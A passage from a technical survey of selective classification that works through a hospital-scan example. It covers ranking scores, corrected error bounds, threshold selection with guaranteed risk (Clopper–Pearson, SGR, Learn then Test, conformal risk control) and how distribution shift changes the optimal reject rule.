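| Softmax response | 0.086, 0.142 | 0.033, 0.052 | 0.031, 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085, 0.008 | 0.033, 0.045 | 0.032, 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081, 0.116 | 0.028, 0.034 | 0.028, 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065, 0.019 | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.026, 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but hardly changed the excess AURC. The ensemble lowered the excess AURC by 16% to 24%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so any difference in its row comes from the score alone. Self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the predictions. Because excess AURC depends on accuracy, better ranking may account for only part of their gains.

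### Where the gap to a perfect ordering comes from

Rabanser and Papernot try to divide the gap between a model's selective accuracy and the reference curve at each coverage level into five sources of error.

| Source | Their measure |
|---|---|
| Label noise | expected error of the best possible label on the accepted inputs |
| Model capacity | average distance between $q(x)$ and the probability of label 1 on the accepted inputs |
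| Ranking | selective accuracy under the order of true risk minus selective accuracy under the model's order |
| Sampling | a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ test inputs |
| Remaining error | imperfect training, changes in the data, an imprecise threshold and tied scores |

They claim that with two labels and unlimited test data, the gap is at most the sum of the first three terms. The bound is false as printed. Suppose label 1 has a probability of 0.3 for every input and the model always predicts it. The model's accuracy is then 0.3, and at a coverage of 0.3 the reference curve is at 1, so the gap is 0.7. Label noise is 0.3, because the best label would be wrong 30% of the time. The capacity term is zero, because the probability of being right equals the probability of label 1 whenever the model predicts label 1. The ranking term is also zero, because all inputs are equally risky.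 The three terms add up to 0.3, which is less than the gap of 0.7.

Replacing the capacity term with the model's average regret makes the bound true but uninformative. Label noise and regret then add up to the whole selective risk, which the gap can never exceed, so the bound holds even without a ranking term.

The proof also assumes that a model with accuracy $a$ is certain to be right on at least a fraction $a$ of inputs. A model that is right with probability 0.7 on every input has an accuracy of 0.7 but is not certain to be right on any of them.

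An exact split has two parts. Let $\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}$ be the selective accuracy on the reference curve, $\text{acc}_{\text{risk}}$ the one under the order of true risk, and $\text{acc}$ the model's own, all at the same coverage. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ref}} - \text{acc} = \underbrace{(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}} - \text{acc}_{\text{risk}})}_{\text{chance in correctness}} + \underbrace{(\text{acc}_{\text{risk}} - \text{acc})}_{\text{ranking error}}.$$

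For a given classifier, a better score can reduce only the second part. The values below are for the model that outputs 0.7 for every scan.

| Coverage | Reference curve | Order of true risk | Model | Gap | Chance | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

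The sampling term in Rabanser and Papernot's formula also needs a correction, because it uses the size of the whole test set. Selective accuracy at a coverage of 0.1 uses only a tenth of the test inputs, so its standard error is about three times as large as at full coverage for the same accuracy.

The experiments still suggest that label noise and model capacity matter. On a broad multiple-choice test, the excess AURC of the language model Gemma 3 fell from 0.107 with 4 billion parameters to 0.082 with 12 billion. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains hard questions with clear answers. Accuracy also differs between the groups, which alone can change the excess AURC.

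### Can another model predict the errors?

A hospital can look for ranking error by training a second model to predict whether the first one's label is wrong. If the second model predicts this better than the first model's total uncertainty does, the scans contain information that the score has missed. Let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and $v(x)$ the second model's estimate of the risk. Its advantage is

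$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - u(x))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - v(x))^2\big].$$

In the example with two halves, total uncertainty is always 0.3 and has a squared error of 0.21. A second model that identifies the machine estimates 0.1 and 0.5, with a squared error of 0.17. Its advantage of 0.04 equals the grouping loss. Gollakota and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, and Rabanser and Papernot restate, that a loss predictor can have a substantial advantage if and only if the model violates multicalibration on a related set of subgroups.

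Rabanser and Papernot claim that ranking error is at most $\sqrt{2a}$ at every coverage, where $a$ is the largest advantage any loss predictor in a given class can achieve. Their proof omits a division by coverage, and the result fails when coverage is low. Suppose a model reports 0.5 for every scan and is right half the time, but is always right on a particular 1% of scans. At a coverage of 0.01, the ranking error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The largest possible advantage is about 0.0025, so the claimed limit is 0.07.

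A corrected bound is easy to prove if the class includes the true risk $r(x)$, in which case $a = \mathbb{E}[(r(x) - u(x))^2]$. Let $A$ be the set of inputs the model accepts at coverage $\phi$, and $A^*$ the set with the lowest true risk. The model accepts the inputs with the lowest $u(x)$, so the total of $u(x)$ over $A$ is at most the total over $A^*$. Therefore

$$\phi \times \text{ranking error} = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,(\mathbf{1}_A - \mathbf{1}_{A^*})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(r - u)(\mathbf{1}_A - \mathbf{1}_{A^*})\big] \le \sqrt{a}\,\sqrt{2\phi}.$$

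The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the two sets differ on at most a fraction $2\phi$ of the inputs. Dividing by $\phi$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2a/\phi}$, which is 0.71 in the example.

A large advantage can come from poor calibration even when the ranking is perfect, although Rabanser and Papernot describe it as a certificate of poor ranking. The model that reported 0.99 and 0.85 ranked the two halves perfectly, but a second model given the true risks has an advantage of 0.065 over it, all due to the first model's poor calibration. The hospital should therefore recalibrate the score before it runs the test.

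Rabanser and Papernot used a small network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from the features in the ResNet's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage hardly changed during training for any method. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for the softmax response and temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or ensembles. On photographs of cars, it grew considerably for every method except the ensemble. They plotted the change since the first pass through the training data, so these results do not show how large the advantage was at the end.

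A hospital can use the second model's estimate as its score if the estimate shows a clear advantage on fresh scans. If it shows none, the second model may have had too few errors to learn from, which may also explain why the least-squares score did so badly in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark.

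## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A hospital with a score that ranks its scans well still has to choose a threshold. Suppose it wants at most 1% of the accepted labels to be wrong. It could pick the lowest threshold that gives a 1% error rate on labelled scans not used in training, but the true error rate at that threshold may well be higher.

Suppose the model accepts 300 of the labelled scans and gets 3 wrong. If its true error rate were 2%, the hospital would still have a 15% chance of seeing 3 or fewer errors. Chance is more likely to mislead the hospital in this way if it tries several thresholds and picks one that showed few errors.

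In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often thresholds chosen this way exceed their target error rate. They simulated scores, chose thresholds from 200 labelled examples with a target of 5%, and checked them on 5,000 new ones. The error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. On recordings of faulty machines and on AI-generated images, it did so in up to 68% of random splits of the data.

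### The exact binomial bound

A guarantee has to allow for luck. Let $\delta$ be the probability with which the hospital lets the guarantee fail, for example 0.05 for 95% confidence. Suppose for now that it fixes one threshold before seeing any labels, and that the model then accepts $n$ of the labelled scans and gets $k$ of them wrong. The upper bound on the true error rate is the value $b$ that solves

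$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ errors if the true error rate is $b$. The bound falls below the true rate only if the sample contains so few errors that the chance of seeing that few was less than $\delta$. Such a sample occurs with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the true rate is. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

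With no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta$, so $b = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$. For 300 accepted scans and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.99%. With 3 errors among the 300, the bound is about 2.6%, although the observed rate is 1%.

If the hospital tries ten thresholds, any of the ten bounds could fail. Allowing each bound a failure probability of 0.05/10 = 0.005 keeps the probability that any of them fails at or below 0.05. The bound for 300 scans without errors then rises to 1.75%.

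The table gives the number of accepted scans that the hospital needs to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

| Errors among the accepted scans | One threshold | Ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 528 |
| 1 | 473 | 740 |
| 2 | 628 | 924 |

Other bounds need far more data when the target is low. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate, so it would need 14,979 scans without errors instead of 299. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, with 200 labelled examples and a 10% target, average coverage was 0.545 with the exact bound and zero with Hoeffding's.

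The exact bound works only for 0/1 loss. If the hospital considers a missed disease worse than a false alarm, it can use a betting bound, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed for any loss with a known maximum. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the average loss is lower than some value $R$. If the true average is $R$ or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so the chance that the stake ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If it does, the hospital can rule out an average loss of $R$ or more. In the same simulation, this bound had an average coverage of 0.494, close to the exact bound's 0.545.

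### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the exact bound to deep networks in 2017 in an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. Its inputs are a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled examples, a target error rate $r^*$ and an allowance $\delta$. It searches for the lowest threshold at which the bound on the error rate is below $r^*$.

1. Sort the examples from lowest to highest confidence. The search range is at first the whole list.
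2. Take the example in the middle of the range and use its confidence as the threshold.
3. Count the examples at or above the threshold and the errors among them. Compute the exact bound with an allowance of $\delta/s$, where $s = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ is the number of search steps.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, continue in the part of the range with lower confidence, which raises coverage. Otherwise continue in the part with higher confidence.
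5. After $s$ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

The algorithm returns the last threshold it tests, even if that threshold doesn't meet the target. With eight examples, the search takes three steps. (Eight is too few for any realistic target, but enough to show the order of the search.) Suppose it tests position 5, where the bound is below the target, and then positions 3 and 4, where the bound is too high. The algorithm returns position 4, although only position 5 met the target. If no threshold meets the target, the search ends at the most confident example and returns a bound close to 1.

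Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem is only about whether the true error rate is below the returned bound. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates it as a guarantee that the error rate is below the target, which follows only if the returned threshold passed. A hospital can fix this by keeping the lowest threshold that passed during the search and rejecting every scan if none did.

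Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with a stated confidence of 99.9%. They used half of each validation set for the search and the other half for testing. The CIFAR results below come from a VGG-16 network and the ImageNet results from a ResNet-50. In the top-5 results, a prediction is wrong only if the true label is not among the network's five most probable labels.

| Dataset and target | Test coverage | Test error | Returned bound |
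|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 78.56% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-100, 2% | 21.34% | 1.87% | 1.97% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 25.85% | 1.64% | 1.99% |
| ImageNet top-5, 2% | 59.35% | 1.89% | 2.00% |

The error rates of 1% at 78.6% coverage and 2% (top-5) at almost 60% coverage were striking for the time. The test error was below the returned bound in all 38 reported experiments.

The returned bounds are lower than the formula gives. On CIFAR-10 with the 1% target, the search half contained about 3,911 accepted images and 31 errors. With $\delta = 0.001$, the exact bound is about 1.3%, and it rises to about 1.5% after dividing $\delta$ among 13 steps. A bound of 0.99% corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.12, or 88% confidence for a single threshold. The ImageNet top-5 bound is also too low, since 269 errors among 14,845 accepted images give about 2.2% even without dividing $\delta$. The network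 reached these error rates on test images, but the figures do not support the stated confidence of 99.9%.

### When the labels also guide the search

The proof also has a gap. It treats the threshold at each step as fixed, but the search chooses each later threshold using the same labels it then uses to compute the bound. A two-step search tests the middle threshold and then one of two others, depending on the first result. The bound could fail at any of these three thresholds, with probability at most $\delta/2$ each, so adding the probabilities guarantees only a limit of $1.5\delta$, not $\delta$. A search over 1,000 examples takes only ten steps but could reach almost any of the 1,000 thresholds.

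The guarantee still holds if the hospital also fixes the candidate thresholds in advance and the true error rate never falls as coverage rises. Call a threshold bad if its true error rate exceeds the target, and good otherwise. If a good threshold fails its test, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are all good. The search can therefore reach a bad threshold only if every good one tested so far has passed. So until a bad threshold passes, the search can reach bad thresholds along only one path, which contains at most $s$ thresholds. Each bad threshold on that path passes with probability at most $\delta/s$, so the probability that any bad threshold passes is at most $\delta$.

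Real scores don't always satisfy the second condition, since a few confident mistakes can make the error rate highest at the strictest thresholds. A hospital that doesn't want to rely on this condition can divide the allowance by the number of thresholds the search could reach. With 1,000 thresholds and a target of 1%, it then needs 986 error-free scans instead of 528.

No published correction of the proof seems to exist. *When should we trust the annotation?* still divides the allowance by the number of search steps. *ShiftGuard* avoids the problem by taking its candidate thresholds from a separate set of images and dividing the allowance among all the thresholds.

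### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the true error rate is above $r^*$. The p-value is the probability that the hospital would see no more errors than it did if the true rate were exactly $r^*$. This p-value is at most $\delta$ exactly when the binomial bound is at most $r^*$.

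Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any testing method that keeps the probability of wrongly rejecting even one null hypothesis below $\delta$. One such method divides $\delta$ among the thresholds. Another, fixed-sequence testing, usually permits higher coverage because it runs every test at the full level $\delta$.

1. Fix the model, the confidence score, the target $r^*$ and the allowance $\delta$.
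2. Without looking at the labels of the calibration scans, choose a list of thresholds $\tau_1 > \tau_2 > \dots > \tau_N$, from strictest to loosest.
3. Start with $j = 1$. Let $n_j$ be the number of calibration scans with a confidence of at least $\tau_j$, and $k_j$ the number of wrong labels among them.
4. Compute the p-value
$$p_j = \sum_{i=0}^{k_j} \binom{n_j}{i}\,(r^*)^i\,(1-r^*)^{n_j-i}.$$
5. If $p_j \le \delta$, record $\tau_j$ as safe and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next threshold. If $p_j > \delta$, or the list has ended, stop.
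6. Return the last threshold recorded as safe. If there is none, abstain on every scan.

Let $\tau_b$ be the first threshold in the list whose true error rate exceeds the target. The procedure can record an unsafe threshold only if $\tau_b$ passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This holds however the true error rate varies along the list, because the proof uses only $\tau_b$.

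In this example the hospital has 1,000 calibration scans, a target of 5% and an allowance of 0.05.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.0002 | safe |
| 0.95 | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 0.003 | safe |
| 0.90 | 700 | 24 | 3.4% | 0.029 | safe |
| 0.80 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 0.29 | stop |
| 0.70 | 900 | 54 | 6.0% | – | not tested |

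The hospital uses a threshold of 0.90 and accepts about 70% of its scans. If it had divided the allowance among the five thresholds, each p-value would have had to be at most 0.01, and it would have accepted about 50% of scans. If it had looked only at the observed error rate, it would have chosen 0.80, but 36 or fewer errors at that threshold would be unsurprising even if the true error rate were 5%.

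The first threshold matters because the procedure ends if it fails. With a target of 1%, a first threshold that accepts fewer than 299 calibration scans fails even if the model makes no errors on them. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. That minimum was enough for their target of 15% but would be far too low for 1%. If the hospital is unsure where to start, it can start at several points in the list and divide the allowance among them.

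### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control instead limits the average loss on a new scan, where the average also runs over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The original method needs a loss that never increases as the threshold rises.

Generalised risk, the share of all scans that the model accepts and gets wrong, has this property. If the hospital has $n$ calibration scans, it chooses the lowest threshold at which

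$$\frac{\text{accepted errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \text{limit}.$$

With the scans in the table and a limit of 2.5%, this gives a threshold of 0.90, because (24 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.025. The extra 1 counts the new scan as if the model got it wrong. The chosen threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one the hospital would choose if it also knew the new scan's label. Each of the 1,001 scans is equally likely to be the new one, so the new scan's average loss at that second threshold is within the limit. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the average loss at the chosen threshold is within the limit too.

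Selective risk is a ratio whose two parts both change with the threshold. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces this ratio with a loss for each scan: 1 for an accepted error, 0 for an accepted right answer and $r^*$ for a rejection. With coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$, the average loss is at most $r^*$ when

$$\phi R + (1-\phi)\,r^* \le r^*, \quad\text{that is, when } R \le r^*.$$

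The left-hand side is the expected cost in Chow's problem with a rejection cost of $r^*$. But rejecting a correctly classified scan now raises its loss from 0 to $r^*$, while rejecting a misclassified one lowers it from 1 to $r^*$. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the average loss, and the proof no longer works.

Angelopoulos shows that the guarantee survives, with some slack, if removing one calibration scan hardly moves the threshold. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when any one scan is removed. The average loss is then at most $r^*$ plus

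$$\beta = \frac{2\max(r^*, 1-r^*)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

For a target of 10%, 1,000 scans and an average $K$ of 3, the slack is about 0.005. It is larger if the error rate among accepted scans stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking, because one scan can then move the threshold a long way.

The paper states that the selective risk $R$ is at most $r^* + \beta$, but this omits dividing $\beta$ by the coverage $\phi$. An average loss of at most $r^* + \beta$ gives $\phi(R - r^*) \le \beta$, so selective risk can be as high as $r^* + \beta/\phi$. For example, with $\phi = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.006$, selective risk can reach 11.2% when the target $r^*$ is 10%.

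In an ImageNet experiment with 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 10%, Angelopoulos estimated the slack at 0.006 by resampling the calibration images. Accuracy on accepted images was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% when the slack was subtracted from the target. Learn then Test was clearly more cautious. No one has yet proved that the resampling estimate of the slack is reliable.

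A method that meets its target on average can give many hospitals a threshold whose error rate is too high. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for years would probably prefer the binomial guarantee, which limits the chance that its own threshold has an error rate above the target. The average guarantee suits a company that calibrates separately for hundreds of hospitals and cares about the total number of errors.

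### Guarantees for language models

The binomial methods apply unchanged to a language model once someone has marked each calibration answer as right or wrong. The score can be any described earlier, such as semantic entropy. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) fixes a list of thresholds before looking at the marks and divides the allowance among them. It then takes the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target, and returns no threshold if no bound is.

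*COIN* (2025) uses the exact bound with the full allowance at each threshold and selects the loosest one that passes. It relies on the error rate typically rising as the threshold loosens. Even if the rate always rose, the search would also have to stop at the first failure, as in fixed-sequence testing, because otherwise each bad threshold would have its own chance of passing by luck.

Some guarantees with similar names concern a different event. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Conformal Language Modeling, a 2024 method that samples a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains at least one acceptable answer. A user who reads only one answer from each set may still see many wrong answers.

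For language models, the marking of answers as right or wrong is a weak point. If another model marks the answers and passes 2% of the wrong ones as right, the guarantee covers only the errors that the marking model detects.

### What the guarantee covers

The binomial guarantee applies to the true error rate among accepted scans from the same distribution as the calibration scans. It no longer applies if the distribution changes, unless the method reweights the calibration data to match. It also does not limit the number of errors in a particular batch. If the true error rate is 1%, there is about a 35% chance that the next 300 accepted scans will contain more than 3 errors.

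The guarantee also doesn't cover how likely the model is to be right about a particular patient. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* cites a proof about models that predict a range for a continuous quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay. If the inputs are also continuous, a model can guarantee a given success rate for each individual input, whatever the distribution, only by giving infinitely wide ranges for almost all inputs. Such a guarantee is difficult because the hospital hardly ever sees two patients with exactly the same data, so it cannot measure an error rate for one of them.

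The average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose the model accepts 10,000 scans, 200 of them from children. A 1% error rate allows 100 errors, so the model could mislabel half of the children's scans and still meet the target. A stricter threshold may even raise the children's error rate. If it accepts only the 30 children's scans the model is most confident about, and 20 of those are mislabeled, their error rate rises from 50% to 67%.

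Zhou and Wang found large differences of this kind with a detector of AI-generated images. They used the exact bound to set one threshold for all images, with a target of 20%. Among the accepted images, the detector classified at most 2% of the fakes from the image generators BigGAN and GLIDE as real, but between 23% and 30% of those from Midjourney and VQDM.

A hospital can test each group separately if it knows the groups in advance and has enough labels. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% in each of ten groups at once, with 95% confidence, it needs at least 528 accepted scans in each group, or 5,280 in total, with no errors among them. This assumes one threshold per group, fixed in advance.

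In a simulation with three groups of 200 calibration examples and a target error rate of 10%, Zhou and Wang computed a threshold for each group and applied the strictest to everyone. Average coverage fell from 0.62 to 0.02. Because the allowance was divided among three groups and 200 thresholds, each group needed at least 83 accepted examples without an error, which the hardest group rarely had. The hospital could keep more coverage by using each group's own threshold, but patients with the same confidence score would then be handled differently depending on their group.

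### What a poor score costs

All of the binomial bounds hold even if the score is bad at separating correct predictions from errors. If the hospital ranked its scans at random, the error rate would be the same at every threshold, and a target below that rate would almost always lead the procedure to reject every scan, making the model useless.

*ShiftGuard* shows how a poor score reduces coverage on CIFAR-10. It compares the softmax response with a score based on how far an image's internal features are from the average for its predicted class. Their AUROCs for detecting errors are 0.92 and 0.82, respectively. The table gives the test coverage of each at a target error rate of 5%, with 95% confidence over all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size in the study.

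| Calibration images | Softmax response | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | no threshold passed |
| 500 | 80.4% | no threshold passed |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.0% |

With the allowance divided by 315, a threshold must accept at least 171 images even if none of them is misclassified, which is more than two thirds of the smallest calibration set. Feature distance ranks some misclassified images among the most trusted, so it needs to accept even more images, and a small calibration set is more likely to have too few.

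Even for the softmax response, the guarantee was very conservative. With 1,000 calibration images, the bound was 4.04%, while the error rate on accepted test images was 2.06%. Fixed-sequence testing might have recovered some of the lost coverage, but the study did not include it. The network was trained only once, so the exact coverages could differ in another run.

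## How distribution shift changes the optimal rule

All the guarantees so far require new scans to come from the same distribution as the calibration scans. The distribution changes when the hospital buys another scanner, takes on older patients or starts seeing a new disease. To see how much of its old rule the hospital can keep, suppose for now that it knows every relevant probability before and after the change.

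The effect of distribution shift on the optimal rule depends on which probabilities change. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the usual classification. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the label probabilities at each input do not. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Under concept shift, the label probabilities for a given input change, for example when a shadow on a scan that used to indicate a tumour no longer does. A further case is an input that belongs to none of the known classes.

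### When only the mix of scans changes

Under covariate shift, a hospital with a fixed rejection cost $c$ can keep its rule, because the true conditional risk $r(x)$ at each input stays the same. If the hospital instead has an error limit or a required coverage, its threshold can change, as it did in the example for Chow's rule when 100 very easy scans were added to the original 100.

Suppose the model mislabels 2% of scans from routine check-ups and 20% of scans from emergencies, and check-ups make up 90% of the total. If the model accepts everything, its error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038, which is within a limit of 0.05. Then a nearby emergency department closes, and half of the scans now come from emergencies. Accepting everything gives an error rate of 0.11. If the model accepts all check-ups and a share $a$ of the emergencies, the limit requires

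$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5a \times 0.20}{0.5 + 0.5a} \le 0.05,$$

so $a$ can be at most 0.2.

| What the hospital has fixed | Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 | Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection cost of 0.1 | accept all check-ups, no emergencies | the same |
| Error limit of 0.05 | accept everything | accept all check-ups and a fifth of the emergencies |
| Coverage of 0.8 | accept eight ninths of the check-ups | accept all check-ups and three fifths of the emergencies |

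The order in which the model accepts scans stays the same. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best order from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. They rank inputs by the density of inputs that the model labels correctly, divided by the density of those it labels wrongly. If the overall accuracy is $A$ and the input density is $p(x)$, this ratio is

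$$\frac{p(x)\,(1 - r(x))/A}{p(x)\,r(x)/(1 - A)} = \frac{1 - A}{A} \cdot \frac{1 - r(x)}{r(x)}.$$

The input density cancels, so covariate shift changes only the constant factor. Heng and Soh conclude that the softmax response is optimal if the model is calibrated. However, they assume that the softmax response equals the probability that the predicted label is correct at every input, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

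A calibrated model may become miscalibrated under covariate shift. The model that assigned 0.7 confidence to every scan was right on 90% of one half and 50% of the other. If scans like those in the harder half become 80% of the total, its accuracy falls to 0.58 while its confidence stays at 0.7.

The hospital can work out the new error rate from its old labelled scans by weighting each one by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. In the example, a check-up gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and an emergency a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Among 1,000 old scans, 18 errors on check-ups and 20 on emergencies count as 10 + 100 = 110 errors, which gives the correct rate of 0.11. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that this works only if every kind of new scan could also occur in the old data.

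### When the class frequencies change

Suppose the hospital trained its model on equal numbers of tumour and clear scans, and the model gives one scan a tumour probability of 0.9. If only 10% of new patients have a tumour, the correct probability for that scan is 0.5.

By Bayes' theorem, $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Label shift leaves $p(x \mid y)$ unchanged, so the hospital can multiply each old label probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one, and then rescale the results to add up to 1:

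$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{old}}(y)}{\sum_k p_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)\; p_{\text{new}}(k)/p_{\text{old}}(k)}.$$

For the scan above, "tumour" gets 0.9 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.18 and "clear" gets 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.18, so each label has a probability of 0.5. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) calls this correction well known and cites Saerens and colleagues, who used it in 2002.

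The table shows what the correction does to Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2.

| Old tumour probability | Old decision | New tumour probability | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | "tumour" | 0.84 | "tumour" |
| 0.90 | "tumour" | 0.50 | abstain |
| 0.60 | abstain | 0.14 | "clear" |
| 0.30 | abstain | 0.05 | "clear" |
| 0.10 | "clear" | 0.01 | "clear" |

After the shift, the model should abstain when the old tumour probability is between 0.69 and 0.97, rather than between 0.2 and 0.8. No threshold on the old softmax response can produce this range. The old response is 0.90 for the scan with a tumour probability of 0.90 and 0.70 for the one with 0.30, so it ranks the first scan as more certain. After the shift, however, the best label is wrong half the time on the first scan and 5% of the time on the second. The hospital has to correct the probabilities before it computes total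 uncertainty, and can then apply the same threshold as before.

The corrected probabilities are still calibrated if the whole set of label probabilities was calibrated before the shift. Within each class, every output of the model is as common as it was before the shift, so Bayes' theorem applies to the outputs just as it does to the scans.

The formula needs the new class frequencies, which the hospital can estimate from unlabelled scans if it doesn't know them. Suppose a scan's only useful feature is a shadow, which appears in 90% of tumour scans and 10% of clear ones, and the model predicts "tumour" whenever a shadow is present. Among the new scans, 18% have a shadow. If a share $\pi$ of the new patients have tumours, then $0.9\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi) = 0.18$, so $\pi = 0.1$. This is the confusion-matrix method, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) traces to Vucetic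 and Obradovic.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes another method, proposed by Saerens and colleagues. The method starts with the old class frequencies, uses them to compute label probabilities for every new scan, averages those probabilities to get a new estimate of the frequencies, and repeats. In the example, the estimated tumour frequency falls from 0.5 to 0.244, 0.162 and then 0.132, approaching 0.1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the estimates converge to the true frequencies only if the model is fully calibrated, and that the model must also be reasonably accurate, a requirement later papers rarely mention.

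### When the meaning of a scan changes

Both estimates of the tumour frequency assume label shift. The unlabelled scans show only that the share with shadows fell from 50% to 18%, which other explanations could account for equally well.

| Explanation | P(tumour), shadow | P(tumour), no shadow | Share of patients with a tumour | Best decision for a shadow, $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: fewer patients of the kind who have shadows | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.244 | "tumour" |
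| Label shift: fewer patients with tumours | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.100 | abstain |
| Concept shift: most shadows now come from a new contrast dye | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.091 | "clear" |

Each of the three explanations calls for a different decision. We can't tell which is correct by collecting more unlabelled scans, which would only confirm that 18% of them have a shadow. The hospital's old labels don't help either, because they come from earlier patients.

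Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even if the hospital knew the full old distribution and the new distribution of inputs, it would need assumptions about the shift that leave only one possible $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. Covariate shift and label shift are both such assumptions, but they lead to different answers.

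Garg and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, and state that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. But the error rates are the same if the old classes were equally common and the classifier's boundary is halfway between the curves. In the shadow example, too, the model's error rate is 10% under either assumption. The best decision about shadows still depends on which assumption holds, so knowing the overall error rate would not be enough to choose a reject rule.

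Several other papers find the same limit. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a two-feature example in which no amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data can show which feature still predicts the label. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the same problem prevents valid and efficient guarantees for every class. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that the new distribution can be recovered under certain assumptions, including that no class's old input distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. But unlabelled data alone cannot show whether such a set of assumptions holds.

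A hospital that cannot tell which explanation is right can average over them, as it did with networks. If it considers covariate shift and label shift equally likely and rules out the third explanation, the probability of a tumour behind a shadow is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Total uncertainty is then 0.3, which exceeds $c = 0.2$, so the model should abstain. A few new labels would help a great deal in distinguishing the two shifts. Among ten scans with shadows, the chance of finding at least eight tumours is 93% under covariate shift and about 5% under label shift.

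### Scans that belong to no known class

An input is an outlier, or out-of-distribution, if none of the labels the model can give is right for it, such as a knee X-ray sent to the chest classifier. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) studies a model that may receive outliers along with normal inputs. The loss is zero for accepting a normal input with the correct label, $\beta$ for accepting one with the wrong label, and $1 - \beta$ for accepting an outlier.

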